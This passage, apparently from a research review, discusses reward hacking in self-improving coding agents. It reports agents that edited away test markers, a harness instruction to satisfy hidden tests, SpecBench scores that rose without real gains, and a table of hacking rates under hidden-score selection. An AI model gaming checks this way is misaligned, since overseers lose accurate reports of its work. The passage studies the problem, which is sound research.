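The control shows that the memory caused the behaviour, but no outer loop selected these agents. They adapted to recorded ratings while their weights stayed frozen, like the inner learners that follow a bandit's payouts. They may also have taken the memory as guidance on what their employer wanted. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt telling them to treat the memories as reference only, the rate of bad actions fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. This reading doesn't explain the roughly half of cases in which the agents still acted badly.

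### Exploits from the model and exploits from selection

In the DGM and similar systems, the language model's weights never change, so selection can't make the model itself more reward-seeking, but it could still make the agent as a whole more so by changing the harness. A harness with the instruction "work out what the hidden tests check and satisfy them" might bring out a tendency the model already had, and selection would favour that harness if it scored better. Nobody has reported measuring whether evolved harnesses do this.

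The exploits are easier to trace. Gradient training had made the model good at reading code and meeting targets before it wrote the edit that removed the markers. Random mutation would almost never have produced such an edit. The outer loop gave the model a score to raise and many attempts, then rewarded the result.

More attempts seem to lead to more exploits. An early version of *SpecBench* measured agents that repeatedly tried to improve a piece of code, such as a program for a graphics processor. The share of cases in which the score rose without a real gain went from 26.4% at 10 steps to 57.8% at 100. The effect doesn't require breeding agents, since these agents were improving code and not themselves.

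Researchers could separate the model's contribution from that of selection by growing two archives with the same frozen model and the same number of rewrites, choosing parents by score in one and at random in the other. If exploits were equally common in both, the model's proposals would explain them. The DGM's baselines can't separate the two contributions, because they remove self-modification or the archive but keep the scoring.

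One system offers evidence that selection can reduce exploits. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, ran an outer loop for eight days on an agent that improves code for AI research. The agent could see one set of scores while it worked, but the outer loop kept a rewrite only if it improved results on data that the agent never saw. Of 99 proposed rewrites, the loop accepted seven. The researchers then tested for reward hacking on a kind of task that had played no part in selection:

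| Agent | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| Agent that people had developed over two years | 39% |
| Evolved agent | 32% |

The starting agent hacked in more than half of cases before the loop had selected anything, so those exploits came from the model and the simple program around it. The fall to 32% comes from a single run, and the researchers haven't identified which rewrites caused it. A hidden score is a plausible reason, because a rewrite that only helped the agent exploit the visible score would not have improved the hidden one.
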